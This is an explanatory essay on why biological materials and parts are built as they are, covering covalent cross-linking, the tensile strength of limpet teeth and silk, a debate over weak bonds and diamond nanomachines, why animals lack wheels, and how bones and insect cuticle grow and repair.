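Animals and plants also add strong bonds late in assembly. Collagen, the main protein of tendon and skin, assembles into fibres through weak contacts. An enzyme then alters some of its side chains so that neighbouring molecules form covalent cross-links. A toxin in sweet pea seeds blocks this enzyme. Young animals that eat the toxin still make collagen fibres, but their bones, skin and blood vessels are dangerously weak.

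Hair and nails consist mainly of keratin, whose filaments form inside living cells. As those cells harden and die, sulphur atoms on neighbouring proteins form covalent disulphide bonds. To perm hair, hairdressers break some of these bonds, then let them form again while the hair is on curlers.

An insect that has just moulted is soft. It stretches its new cuticle to full size, and reactive molecules then link the proteins and harden it. Plants likewise add most of the lignin in wood after a cell has stopped expanding. Enzymes make small dissolved molecules reactive, which then join into a covalent network around the cellulose fibres. If the cross-links formed earlier, they would lock in mistakes and stop the cuticle or cell wall from expanding.

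### How strong the materials are

Tensile strength is the stress at which a material breaks when pulled. Barber, Lu and Pugno (2015), in *Extreme strength observed in limpet teeth*, measured it in the teeth that limpets use to scrape rock. They glued the tip of a tooth to a microscope probe, carved it into a thin strip with an ion beam and pulled until it snapped. The strength was between 3.0 and 6.5 gigapascals. They cite values of up to 4.5 gigapascals for spider silk and 6.5 for Toray's high-performance carbon fibre T1000G. *Biomimetic generation of the strongest known biomaterial found in limpet tooth* puts the maximum for silk at only 2.9. The blogger bhauth gives figures for manufactured diamond film in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*.

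| Material | Tensile strength (gigapascals) | Usual or reported test piece |
|---|---|---|
| Limpet tooth | 3.0 to 6.5 | Microscopic strips from teeth about 0.1 mm long |
| Spider silk | Up to 2.9 or 4.5 | Single threads, a few thousandths of a millimetre thick |
| Kevlar | About 3 to 3.6 | Yarn or resin-soaked strands |
| T1000G carbon fibre | 6.5 | Resin-soaked strands of thousands of filaments |
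| Diamond film | 0.23 to 0.41 | Films 6 mm wide and 0.25 mm thick |

The best biological fibres therefore approach the best engineered ones, but the limpet result needs some caution. Only about one in ten prepared samples was tested successfully, mainly because they shifted as the glue set. If weaker samples were also more likely to break early, the published range is too high.

Small samples also tend to be stronger because they have less room for flaws. Barber and colleagues found no loss of strength over a fourfold range of lengths, but every sample was microscopic. A limpet tooth is only about as long as a hair is thick, whereas manufacturers can supply carbon fibre by the kilometre.

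The reason for the tooth's strength is also uncertain. Barber and colleagues attribute it to fibres of iron oxide about 20 nanometres thick, too thin to contain a damaging flaw, and say that mineral fills about 80 per cent of the tooth's volume. *The Role of Confinement in Biomineralization* gives only about 12 per cent iron oxide and 10 per cent silica by mass, with most of the rest chitin, so the two descriptions can hardly be of the same material.

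### The dispute over weak bonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that organisms are weak because van der Waals forces hold their proteins together. These are weak attractions between nearby atoms, and he likens them to static cling. He says a superhuman AI could design microscopic machines with covalent bonds throughout, and that these could be far tougher than bacteria.

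A physicist who blogs as titotal replied that biology is full of covalent bonds. They hold each amino acid together, join it to the next in the chain and sometimes link distant parts of a folded protein. Wood, horn and shell also show that organisms can make strong materials. Yudkowsky answered that a structure fails at its weakest link, so a frame of steel beams with taped joints is only as strong as the tape. A later version of his argument appears in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. It accepts lignin, keratin and bone as exceptions but holds that evolution rarely finds such solutions.

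Yudkowsky is largely right about what holds a protein in its folded shape. The folded form of a typical protein is only about 20 to 60 kilojoules per mole more stable than the unfolded chain, less than a fifth of the energy of one carbon-carbon bond. Egg white sets because heat unfolds its proteins, although their chains remain intact. But "van der Waals" is too narrow a name for these forces, because hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to avoid water matter at least as much. Disulphide bonds also reinforce some proteins.

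His weakest-link argument is less convincing for tissues that carry loads. A chain fails at its weakest link because every link bears the full load, but the weak contacts between long molecules share the load because they lie side by side. In silk, collagen and cellulose, covalent bonds run along the fibre. As bhauth points out, weak contacts can pass enough force between cellulose fibres because the fibres have so much surface area. Breaking about 35 hydrogen bonds, at roughly 10 kilojoules per mole each, takes as much energy as breaking one carbon-carbon bond, so a long enough molecule may break before it slides free of its neighbours. This comparison is rough, because resistance to pulling depends on how steeply a bond's energy rises as it stretches.

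Kevlar works in a similar way. *Why is Flesh So Weak?*, a later post on the question, describes Kevlar as stiff chains, covalently bonded along their length, that lie side by side with weaker attractions between them. Kevlar is strong, so weak bonds between molecules don't necessarily make a material weak.

Flaws often affect a material's strength more than bond energy does. By a common rule of thumb, a flawless material should have a strength between a thirtieth and a tenth of its stiffness. For diamond that would be roughly 35 to 100 gigapascals, but the films that bhauth cites broke at about a hundredth of the lower value. Yudkowsky himself accepts that bone is weaker than diamond mainly because of irregularities and fault lines, not because its bonds have less energy. Bond energy matters more in very small objects, which can be nearly free of flaws. Diamond needles a few hundred nanometres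 thick have come close to the theoretical limit in bending tests. Weak bonds also better explain the weakness of soft tissue, since the fatty molecules in a cell membrane have no covalent bonds between them.

### Whether a stronger design could work

A stronger material is not always practical for an organism, and Kevlar is an example. *Why is Flesh So Weak?* points out that a similar polymer could form from a single ingredient, p-aminobenzoic acid, which is fairly common in nature. However, manufacturers spin Kevlar from hot sulphuric acid so that its chains line up. Spiders spin silk from a watery solution, and silk stretches much further than Kevlar before it breaks. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the single-ingredient polymer would be as strong as Kevlar. Even if it were, an animal would have to align the chains without the acid, and the fibre would protect less against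 a piercing tooth than against a pull.

Diamond is much harder for a cell to make than bone mineral, which forms from ions that dissolve in water. Yudkowsky thinks that enzymes might be able to make diamond but that evolution would struggle to find them, which would be a selection limit. According to bhauth, it is a construction limit, because adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediate molecules that an enzyme could not stabilise. Most carbon atoms in diamond bond to four others, and once three of those bonds are in place, the gentler reactions that pass through a temporary double bond are no longer possible. Two commenters with relevant knowledge agreed that making diamond with an enzyme would be very difficult, though one of them could imagine possible routes. Some enzymes do handle very reactive intermediates, so the case for a construction limit is strong but not proven.

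The molecular machines in this debate would be built by devices that move atoms or small groups of atoms directly into position, rather than by self-assembly. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such devices in *Nanosystems* (1992). One design is a set of gears with about 3,500 atoms. Robert Freitas later designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or corundum vessel a thousandth of a millimetre wide that would store gas at 1,000 atmospheres. He calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Nobody has built either device, and the If Anyone Builds It supplement concedes that the blood cell might not work as designed. The existence of carbon fibre, Kevlar and diamond film does not show that anyone can make a working machine atom by atom.

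Direct placement would avoid the need for wrong parts to fall off by themselves, but titotal raises another difficulty. A tool that grips a carbon atom with a covalent bond must break that bond to release the atom, without pulling it back off the surface. An enzyme usually grips its target through weak contacts and changes shape as it works, so it can release the product easily. This does not rule out stronger machinery. Chemists have made small catalysts held together entirely by covalent bonds, and some work without changing shape much, though they are generally less active than enzymes.

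Protein has a clearer advantage in recycling. Water can split the bonds between amino acids, and although this takes centuries at room temperature, enzymes make it fast enough for a cell to break down a worn protein and reuse the pieces. Diamond has no such bonds, and the usual way to break it down is to burn it at several hundred degrees. A factory could replace a worn diamond part, but a machine that had to grow and renew itself would need some other way to recover its materials.

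## Freely rotating parts

Wheels are the best-known device that engineers use almost everywhere and animals seem to lack. The anatomist Michael LaBarbera opened his 1983 article *Why the Wheels Won't Go* by calling the question of why animals have none part of biology's "professional folklore". He remarked that every biologist has a favourite set of explanations, though the formal literature rarely discusses them. Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don’t Animals Have Wheels?* reprints these opening lines.

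### What counts as free rotation

A freely rotating part can make any number of full turns relative to the body without unwinding. A car wheel and a ship's propeller can do this. A knee cannot, because it swings through part of a circle and then has to swing back. A sperm's tail cannot either. Its tip may sweep round in circles, but the tail only bends, first one way and then another, as an arm does when it stirs a pot.

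Young *Issus* planthoppers, which are small jumping insects, even have gears. A curved row of teeth at the top of one hind leg meshes with a matching row on the other, so both legs kick at almost the same moment. Each gear covers only part of a circle and turns back after the jump, so living tissue can connect it to the body.

Many organisms roll, but they turn their whole body, so they need no rotating joint. *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?* (Scholtz, 2008) describes a mantis shrimp that somersaults backwards to the sea when a wave strands it on a beach, and a desert spider that pulls in its legs and rolls down slopes. Some dung beetles walk backwards and push a ball of dung with their hind legs, whose tips act as an axle for the ball. Scholtz considers this the closest thing to a wheel in nature, but the beetle builds the ball rather than growing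 it.

### Why a living wheel is hard to grow

Blood vessels, nerves and skin normally run unbroken from the body into a limb. If the joint rotated freely, they would twist tighter with every turn until they tore. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould centred his 1981 essay *Kingdoms Without Wheels* on this problem. *Counterfactual Question of the Day* quotes Gould asking how blood, nutrients and nerve impulses could cross the gap to feet that were wheels.

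Muscles are also hard to use for turning a wheel, because a muscle pulls by shortening between two points, one on each side of a joint, and has to lengthen before it can pull again. Muscles can therefore turn one only through a linkage such as a crank. A cyclist's legs work this way, but bicycle pedals also spin freely on the ends of their cranks, so an animal that grew the whole mechanism would need even more rotating joints.

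A wheel with no blood supply could get some oxygen by diffusion, the spreading of molecules through their own random motion. The limit on its size follows from a short calculation. Suppose a sphere of tissue uses oxygen everywhere at the same rate, M. In a steady state, the oxygen that diffuses inward through any inner sphere of radius r must equal what the tissue inside that sphere uses:

4πr² × D × (dC/dr) = (4/3)πr³ × M

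D is the diffusivity of oxygen, which measures how readily it spreads, and dC/dr is how steeply its concentration rises towards the outside. The equation gives dC/dr = Mr/3D. Adding this up from the centre to the surface, at radius R, gives a total difference in concentration of MR²/6D. The sphere reaches its greatest possible size when the oxygen at the centre just falls to zero, so that the whole surface concentration, C, is used up on the way in:

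R = √(6DC / M)

Oxygen's diffusivity in tissue is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, and water in contact with air holds about 0.25 moles of oxygen per cubic metre. For resting tissue, a reasonable rate of use is 1.9 × 10⁻³ moles per cubic metre per second, somewhat below the average for a resting human body. The radius then comes to about 1.1 millimetres. Other shapes change the number in the formula but not the scale of the answer:

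| Shape of tissue | Formula | Greatest thickness (millimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2 × √(6DC / M) | 2.2 |
| Long cylinder | 2 × √(4DC / M) | 1.8 |
| Flat sheet with oxygen on both faces | 2 × √(2DC / M) | 1.3 |

The limit applies to thickness, so a living disc could in principle be as wide as a dinner plate if it were only a millimetre thick, but it would hardly support an animal's weight. Deep in the body, the surrounding fluid may contain only a fifth as much oxygen, which would cut the maximum thickness by more than half. Hard-working tissue would have to be thinner still, but tissue that used a hundredth as much oxygen could be ten times as thick. Cartilage has few cells and already gets its oxygen by diffusion, so a cartilage wheel could be much larger than one made of muscle.

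Engineers pass fluids and electricity across rotating joints. Science Musings (1993) cites sliding contacts in electric motors and pressurised seals in chemical reactors, and argues that nature must in principle be able to do whatever engineers can. That does not follow, because engineers also harden steel in furnaces, which no organism could do. A leaky seal might be good enough for an insect, whose blood flows around its organs outside closed vessels, but biologists know of no animal that supplies a living, rotating part through such a seal.

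### How the bacterial motor works

About half of known bacteria have at least one flagellum, a long corkscrew filament that works as a propeller. Biologists confirmed that it rotates in the 1970s, when they fixed flagella to a glass surface and the cell bodies spun instead. For a swimmer this small, water is effectively so viscous that a stiff paddle moving back and forth would make no headway, but a turning corkscrew does.

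The motor is around 45 nanometres wide, tens of thousands of times smaller than the limit for living tissue. According to Science Musings, Gould attributed this exception to how well diffusion works over such short distances. The rotating part is also made of protein molecules and contains no cells, so it uses no oxygen and needs no nerve.

The cell builds the motor in place, largely by self-assembly. *Structural basis of the bacterial flagellar motor rotational switching* describes the main parts. The MS ring sits in the cell's inner membrane, and the C ring assembles on it. The MS ring also houses an export apparatus, which sends proteins outwards through the hollow centre of the growing flagellum. These proteins attach at the far end, forming first the rod, which serves as a drive shaft, then a flexible joint called the hook, and then the filament. The LP ring acts as a bushing, a sleeve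 that steadies a turning shaft. It forms around the rod, so the cell never has to insert the rod into a finished ring.

This arrangement also lets building material get into a rotating part. The inner end of the hollow shaft opens into the cell, so proteins can enter the shaft from the surrounding fluid without a pipe connecting the fixed and rotating parts.

Fixed units called stators surround the rotor and power it. They let ions, usually protons, flow into the cell, driven by differences in concentration and voltage across the membrane. *Scrutinizing Stator Rotation in the Bacterial Flagellum* explains that in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the stator protein MotB anchors these units to the cell wall, while another stator protein, MotA, touches the rotor.

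High-resolution images have recently changed biologists' understanding of how this contact produces rotation. *Structure and Dynamics of the Bacterial Flagellar Motor Complex* reports that stators from several species share one arrangement, a ring of five MotA proteins around a pair of MotB proteins. In the model that most researchers now favour, passing ions turn the MotA ring around the fixed MotB pair, and its edge pushes the larger C ring round. The images are static, however, so researchers have only inferred from the MotA ring's shape that it turns.

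The same model helps explain how the motor reverses. *CryoEM structures reveal how the bacterial flagellum rotates and switches direction* presents structures of the *Salmonella* C ring in both states, at resolutions of 0.4 to 0.6 nanometres. The site where the stator binds faces outwards when the rotor is set to turn anticlockwise. In the clockwise state, parts of the ring have swung 180 degrees and the site faces inwards. A small gear that always turns the same way will drive a large ring in one direction from outside and in the opposite direction from inside. The cell could therefore reverse its propeller without reversing the flow of ions.

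The cell can replace parts of the motor while it runs. When thicker fluid makes the flagellum harder to turn, more stators join the motor, and some leave when the load falls. In experiments on *E. coli*, biologists attached a fluorescent tag to MotB, a stator protein, then bleached the tags in one working motor and saw unbleached MotB replace the bleached protein within minutes. The cell can do this because many stators share the load and each attaches separately.

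### Other rotating structures

Biologists now find rotary motors throughout the living world, although popular accounts often call the flagellum the only wheel in nature. The flagellar motor was the only biological rotary motor known for more than 20 years, as *Rotary Nanomotors in the Rear View Mirror* recounts. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* counts three: the flagellar motor and the two halves of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP. In one half, a flow of protons turns a ring and a central shaft. The shaft turns inside the other half and repeatedly changes that half's shape, which drives the reaction that makes ATP. The second half can also run in reverse, using ATP to turn the shaft. All known organisms have this enzyme, so every animal contains an enormous number of freely rotating parts.

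That count of three leaves out the archaellum, the filament that archaea use to swim. Archaea are single-celled microbes that form a separate group from bacteria. An archaellum looks and rotates like a flagellum, but it runs on ATP and seems to have evolved from hair-like structures on the cell surface. Rotary swimming therefore evolved at least twice.

Some bacteria that glide over surfaces probably use rotary motors as well. When researchers prevented *Flavobacterium johnsoniae* from gliding and tethered it to glass by one of its surface proteins, the cell spun about the attachment point, which is good evidence for a rotary motor. How the motor produces gliding is less certain, but one proposal is that it moves a belt of sticky proteins along the cell, as a toothed wheel drives a rack.

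In the 1970s, microscopists described a single-celled organism from a termite's gut whose front end, or head, turned continuously in one direction relative to the rest of the cell. The cell membrane covered the head and body without a gap. Membrane molecules are not strongly bonded to one another, so they could slide past each other at the neck without the membrane twisting up. This shows that a continuous covering can cross a freely rotating joint, although skin would still tear because its proteins are cross-linked. *Pseudotrichonympha leei, Pseudotrichonympha lifesoni, and Pseudotrichonympha pearti, new species of parabasalian flagellates* reports a rotating structure in other termite-gut organisms, whose cells average between about 0.26 and 0.39 millimetres long. This structure lies inside the cell, where fluid could carry it round without anything like a bearing.

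The crystalline style, a clear rod in the gut of many clams and some snails, is the only strong candidate large enough to see without a microscope. Cells at one end secrete the rod inside a narrow sac, and the other end projects into the stomach, where it slowly dissolves and releases digestive enzymes. Cilia, tiny beating hairs that line the sac, turn the rod by dragging on the fluid around it. The turning rod winds in strings of mucus and food.

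The style avoids both problems of a living wheel because it is a secretion that needs no blood, and the cilia that drive it don't have to attach to it. However, estimates of its speed vary widely, and biologists are unsure whether it turns continuously in a living animal. *The crystalline style of molluscs* notes that observers have seen it speed up, slow down, stop and start. The paper argues that this unsteadiness would help digestion, because uneven stirring mixes thick fluids much better than steady stirring. A rod that pauses can still be a freely rotating part, as long as it never has to turn back to unwind. The paper also mentions that some pearls rotate inside the pouch where they grow, but a pearl is a mollusc's response to irritation, not an organ.

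### Whether wheels would be useful

In 1983, LaBarbera and the physiologist Jared Diamond asked whether an animal would benefit from wheels if it could have them. *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* (alpines, 1983), a post to an online discussion group, copied long passages and some of the numbers from Diamond's article in *Nature*. According to those numbers, a person uses 0.75 calories to move each gram of body weight one kilometre on foot, 0.57 in a wheelchair and 0.15 on a bicycle. Cycling was the most efficient form of travel in the comparison, and a swimming salmon used 0.4 calories.

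Such savings depend on a smooth, hard surface. Diamond put rolling resistance on medium to hard soil at five to eight times that on concrete, and on sand at ten to fifteen times. If rolling resistance accounted for all of a cyclist's effort, a fivefold increase would make cycling take as much energy as walking. Cyclists also spend energy pushing air aside, which soil does not affect, so they should keep some advantage on firm soil and lose it on sand. *Collision-based energetic comparison of rolling and hopping over obstacles* (Giardina and Iida, 2018) cites a comparison on an off-road track in which cyclists and runners used similar amounts of energy, but the cyclists finished significantly faster.

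Obstacles are a greater problem, particularly for small animals. A wheel may be unable to climb a step taller than about 40 per cent of its height, so a pebble could stop a wheeled ant. Vegetation would also force a wheeled animal to keep changing direction. Diamond imagined a rat with retractable roller skates and concluded that it would keep them retracted in most places with plants.

Giardina and Iida calculated what even a passable obstacle costs. When a rigid wheel of mass m and radius R, moving at speed u, strikes a bump of height h, it loses some of its energy in the collision. If the bump is low compared with the wheel, their equation for this loss reduces to roughly

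energy lost = m × u² × h / R

The wheel loses about as much energy again when it comes down on the other side. Hopping over the bump takes m × g × h of energy, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Rolling therefore takes more energy than hopping once u² exceeds about half of gR. For a wheel two centimetres across, the threshold is about 0.2 metres per second, which is slow for a mouse.

The full model, with the proportions of real animals, gave a similar result. Hopping began to use less energy than rolling at roughly the speeds at which animals change gait, and tests with a wooden wheel largely confirmed the predicted collision losses. However, the model favours hopping because it omits two facts. Soft tyres return some of the energy of a collision, and muscle uses several times as much energy as it delivers to a jump.

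People have also given up wheels where the ground did not suit them. University of Houston's *A Man with Wheels?* retells Gould's account of how camels replaced carts, and according to Scholtz, the change in the Middle East lasted several hundred years. The people who made this change could build wheels, so the difficulty of growing one did not affect their decision. This is good evidence that wheels can be a poor choice without roads. Gould nevertheless blamed animals' lack of wheels on their anatomy in the same essay.

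Terrain does not matter in water, but Diamond argued that fish have something better than a propeller. Ship propellers turn about 60 per cent of the power they receive into useful thrust, and the best aircraft propellers up to 90 per cent. A flexible fin that beats from side to side can reach 96 to 98 per cent, and Diamond credited large fish with values in this range. The comparison with ships exaggerates the gap, since the propeller of the *Gossamer Condor*, a human-powered aircraft, achieved 88 per cent. Thrust is also hard to measure in a swimming fish, because thrust and drag act on the same body. Still, there is little sign that a fish would gain much from a propeller.

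Diamond's conclusion that animals lack wheels because they are better off without them is too sweeping. Scholtz points out that some habitats are smooth and hard enough for rolling to be an advantage. Diamond's argument also covers only travel. Rough ground would not affect a rotating pump or stirrer inside the body, and the crystalline style, a rotating rod in the stomachs of many molluscs, suggests that such a part can be useful.

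### Steps towards a wheel

The biologist Richard Dawkins instead proposed a limit set by natural selection. In a 1996 newspaper article quoted in Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, he suggested that the wheel may be obvious to an engineer yet "unattainable in evolution" because it lies on the far side of a deep valley. Height here represents reproductive success, and natural selection cannot lead a population downhill. Dawkins also thought the problem of tangled blood vessels and nerves was too obvious to need explaining.

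A badly fitting cart wheel still turns, only with more friction, so Live Science is wrong to make the further claim that a wheel must work perfectly to work at all. Rotating filaments have also evolved in both bacteria and archaea. Several parts of the flagellar motor resemble the syringe that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells, so they may have been useful for exporting proteins before anything rotated. The style may have had useful forerunners too, since some snails have a softer rod of mucus and waste in the same part of the gut, also turned by cilia.

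The fitness valley is more plausible if the wheel evolves from a leg. A joint could evolve to swing further and further, but to rotate freely it would eventually have to lose the vessels and nerves that cross it. The animal would then lose the use of its foot before it had a working wheel.

Scholtz avoids this difficulty by suggesting a wheel that was never alive. A ring of horn or some secreted substance could form around a projection from the body, while nearby glands supplied a lubricant. Earthworms do something similar when the thickened band around their body secretes a ring of mucus, which then comes loose from the skin. Diamond similarly pointed out that animals already carry claws, hair and scales that have no blood supply. Scholtz accepts that such a wheel could only roll passively, but the animal might push itself along with its tail, much as a person on roller skates moves without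 any muscle turning the wheels.

The construction argument therefore holds for a thick wheel of living tissue and for any wheel that muscle would have to turn without a linkage. It does not explain why animals lack wheels of dead material. Cells might be unable to make a round, close-fitting ring, free it from its base and replace it when it wore out, but nobody has shown this. In most habitats, rough ground is enough to explain why animals don't travel over land on wheels. The shortage of rotating parts inside animals is harder to explain. An implanted heart pump with a spinning rotor can move a patient's blood for years, but the nearest equivalent that biologists have found in any animal is a dissolving, rotating rod that stirs a clam's stomach.

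## Parts that must grow, keep working and be repaired

Explanations of what biology cannot build often fail to distinguish three demands on an animal's parts: that they grow while in use, are built from within the body, and can be repaired. A part can meet some of these demands but not others. A fingernail grows while in use and is made by the body's own cells, but a crack in it never heals and only moves towards the tip until someone cuts it off.

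### Growing while in use

A human heart starts to beat about three weeks after conception, when it is little more than a tube. It keeps pumping as it bends, divides into four chambers and grows to adult size.

A thigh bone has to carry a child's weight while it grows to several times its length at birth. As *Growth Plate Chondrocytes* describes, the embryo first makes a model of the bone in cartilage, which blood vessels invade and bone then replaces. A thin disc of cartilage called the growth plate remains near the end of the bone. Cells in this disc divide, stack up in columns and swell. The oldest cells either turn into bone-forming cells or die, leaving a scaffold on which other cells build bone. According to *Differential aging of growth plate cartilage underlies differences in bone length*, the speed of growth depends mainly on two quantities:

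growth per day = new cells per column per day × height of a swollen cell

The knee end of a child's thigh bone gains roughly a centimetre a year, or 0.027 millimetres a day. If a swollen cell is about 0.03 millimetres tall, each column of cells needs only about one new cell a day.

The bone lengthens behind the joint, so the joint surface moves outwards intact and stays in use. A cap of bone also develops between the joint and the growth plate. *Postnatal skeletal growth is driven by the epiphyseal stem cell niche* reports that this cap protects the plate's cells from the body's weight.

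The growth plate is still the least rigid part of a long bone. *Preclinical Studies on Mesenchymal Stem Cell-Based Therapy for Growth Plate Cartilage Injury* cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of childhood fractures involve the plate, though it is only a few millimetres thick, and these injuries can disturb later growth. But according to *The Crosstalk Between Cartilage and Bone in Skeletal Growth*, the flexible cartilage also absorbs part of the shock on a growing bone. The weakness ends when bone replaces the plate and growth stops.

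An insect's skeleton is a shell around its body. Most of the shell cannot stretch once it has hardened, so the insect has to moult to grow. *How the Ecdysozoan Changed Its Coat* describes the steps. The skin cells separate from the old shell and secrete a new, soft one underneath. The muscles keep pulling on the old shell until the insect sheds it, by which time their attachments to the new shell are ready. The insect then swallows air or water to stretch the new shell and hold it in shape while it hardens.

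Crabs moult in much the same way. *New Functions of Arthropod Bursicon* reports that a blue crab's shell has essentially no hardness during the moult, so fluid pressure has to support the body. About 70 per cent of the increase in size happens within roughly an hour of shedding, while the shell is still pliable.

In *Adaptive changes in locust kicking and jumping behaviour during development*, Norman (1995) measured how long the weakness lasts in locusts. A locust kicks by tensing two opposing muscles in its hind leg, which bends parts of the leg like a spring, and then relaxing one of the muscles. Norman held the leg bent and stimulated the muscle that straightens it, at rates up to the highest its nerve uses in a kick. He tested ten locusts at each age.

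| Days after the final moult | Legs that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | The thigh caved in near the body |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | The shin broke near the knee |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | The muscle's internal tendon broke |
| 14 | 2 of 10 | The muscle's internal tendon broke |

Locusts avoid most of this danger by changing their behaviour. On the day of the moult, they never kicked when Norman stroked their wings with a paintbrush, but three days later they kicked at their full rate. A full-force kick could probably still break many legs at that age, so the locusts presumably kicked with less force. Breaking a leg is harmful. Males that had lost a hind leg spent 43 per cent less time mounted on females, and their jumps had 40 per cent less energy.

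A bone therefore has a weak layer for years, while a moulting animal is weak all over for hours or days. Animals can have stiff, load-bearing parts with either method. Growing while in use is harder for mechanisms whose pieces must fit closely, because every piece has to change size without spoiling the fit.

### Building from within

Like bearing rings, the turbine blades in a jet engine are made by equipment that can be made of entirely different materials. Manufacturers pour molten nickel alloy, at around 1,500 °C, into a ceramic mould with ceramic cores inside it, in a vacuum furnace. They draw the mould slowly out of the heat so that the metal solidifies as a single crystal, then dissolve the cores to leave channels for cooling air.

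An animal has to take in the ingredients for its parts through the gut or skin, carry them in fluid to the right cells, and secrete them in a form that hardens outside the cell. Bone-forming cells secrete collagen, and calcium and phosphate ions from the blood then crystallise in and around it. These requirements affect a part's structure as well as its ingredients. Crustaceans deposit the outer layers of a new shell before they moult and most of the inner layer afterwards. *Structural diversity of crustacean exoskeletons and its implications for biomimetics* warns that some features of the shell may result from this sequence and have no mechanical purpose.

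An animal that reshapes a part also has to remove material. Specialised cells dissolve bone with acid and an enzyme, so the marrow cavity can widen as the bone thickens on the outside. Insects digest some of the old shell before they shed it and reuse the products. If an animal's cells could make a material but not dissolve it, the animal could only add to a part made of it or discard the whole part. A metal thigh bone would have this problem even if cells could deposit the metal.

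Animals usually make their own parts, but some use objects they find. Prawns sense which way is down from the weight of sand grains in a small pit on the head. They lose the grains at each moult and put in new ones. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl gave moulting prawns iron filings instead of sand. The prawns put the filings in their pits, and when he held a magnet nearby, they tilted as if the direction of gravity had changed. Many birds also swallow stones to grind their food. An animal can therefore use a material that its cells could never make, but only if it can find the piece ready-made and the piece needs no precise shape.

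### What repair costs a bone

Walking and running produce small cracks in bone, typically about 0.4 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide (Taylor, Hazenberg and Lee, 2007, *Living with cracks*). Repeated loading can make a crack grow even when no single load is close to breaking the bone. Engineers call this fatigue. *Fatigue as the missing link between bone fragility and fracture* (Acevedo, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2018) attributes more than 80 per cent of failures in engineered materials and structures to it.

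A bone repairs cracks by replacing the material around them. One group of cells digs a tunnel about 0.2 millimetres wide through the bone, advancing about 0.04 millimetres a day. Another group follows and lines the tunnel with new bone. This process, called remodelling, replaces a few per cent of an adult's skeleton each year.

If bone were replaced at random at 4 per cent a year, it would take an average of 25 years to reach any given crack. Bone does better because it directs some of the replacement to damaged areas. *Mechanoregulation of Bone Remodeling and Healing as Inspiration for Self-Repair in Materials* describes a mathematical model in which cells remove damaged bone about five times as fast as chance would predict, which would cut the average wait to about five years. The fivefold figure was estimated from animal experiments. Only about 30 per cent of bone replacement is aimed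 at damage, according to *Effect of athletic fatigue damage and the associated bone targeted remodeling*, which links the rest partly to the body's calcium balance.

Biologists do not fully understand how cells find a crack. Living cells in bone connect to one another by thin extensions that run through fine channels. Taylor and colleagues calculated that the two faces of a crack can slide past each other and cut these extensions like scissors, and microscopy showed that this happens. The broken ends may release a chemical signal that attracts the digging cells.

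All this requires cells and blood vessels, and the spaces that hold them take up about 5 per cent of the volume of dense bone. Losing that much material would by itself raise the average stress in the remaining bone by about 5 per cent. A round hole across the direction of load would be much worse, because it can triple the stress at its edge. The repair tunnels mostly run along the bone, roughly parallel to the main load, so they should weaken it much less.

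Bone repair becomes more dangerous when it has to speed up, because the cells remove old bone before they replace it. The extra tunnels raise the stress on the remaining bone and can cause more cracks. Taylor and colleagues describe this as a potential instability. It may contribute to stress fractures in athletes and military recruits who suddenly start to run or march long distances, although these fractures could also occur simply because damage builds up faster than the cells can repair it.

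The best evidence for the value of repair is that when researchers suppress it with drugs or genetic changes, bones still form and grow but later break spontaneously as damage builds up. Damage also makes bone less stiff before it breaks. *Self-Repair of Rat Cortical Bone Microdamage after Fatigue Loading In Vivo* cites bending tests in which stiffness fell by up to 41 per cent.

Ageing has a similar effect, since repair slows while the bone becomes less resistant to fatigue. In tests on bone from human cadavers, the number of loads a sample survived fell exponentially with the donor's age. Acevedo and colleagues also cite a study of 54 elderly patients with a broken hip, perhaps a quarter of whom had a stress fracture first. These patients described the leg giving way after days of growing pain, so the fracture may have caused the fall. The evidence is suggestive but depends partly on what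 patients remembered after an accident.

Taylor and colleagues argue that repair lets an animal have lighter bones, because a skeleton that never cracked would have to be thicker. Aircraft designers likewise keep a fuselage light by accepting that cracks will grow and relying on inspectors to find them in time. For an animal that has to carry its skeleton for decades, lighter bones are therefore probably worth losing 5 per cent of the bone to holes.

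### Parts that never repair themselves

Bone depends on repair, but organisms also use many important parts that cannot mend themselves. Tooth enamel is the hardest tissue in the human body, and the cells that make it are gone by the time the tooth comes through the gum. Minerals in saliva can restore a slightly softened surface, but no cell can fill a hole. Feathers, hair and claws are also dead when in use. A stag grows its antlers as living bone, but their blood supply largely shuts down before the mating season, so it fights with bone that is mostly dead.

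Some of these animals replace the whole part. Sharks grow new teeth throughout life, birds shed and regrow their feathers, and stags drop their antlers every year. Others add new material at the base, as in a claw or a rat's front tooth. The rat's tooth has hard enamel at the front and softer material at the back that wears faster, which keeps the edge sharp. Locust jaws, which have cutting edges hardened with zinc, also sharpen themselves as they slide past each other, according to the editorial *composite materials in biological and bioinspired systems*.

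Insect shell is not alive either, but the skin cells beneath most of it can add material. In *Age-related responses to injury and repair in insect cuticle*, O'Neill, DeLandro and Taylor (2019) found that young adult locusts showed no significant loss of strength three weeks after an injury, while older ones recovered only about 70 per cent of their original strength.

The thin membrane of the wings is different, because it has few living cells and an adult locust never moults again. *Veins Improve Fracture Toughness of Insect Wings* reports that the membrane has only a quarter of the fracture toughness (resistance to the spread of a crack) of a locust's leg, and behaves much like dried-out leg shell. Dry membrane helps a desert insect, because moist wings would lose water or need a heavier coating to retain it.

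In *Fatigue of insect cuticle*, locust wings failed after 100,000 loads at 46 per cent of the stress that breaks them in a single load, while legs withstood the same number of loads at 76 per cent. A locust beats its wings about 20 times a second, so it reaches 100,000 beats in less than an hour and a half. Since locusts can fly for many hours, ordinary flight must stress the wings much less than the test did. The wings therefore last because they are stronger than ordinary flight requires, and they need to last only for the insect's short adult life.

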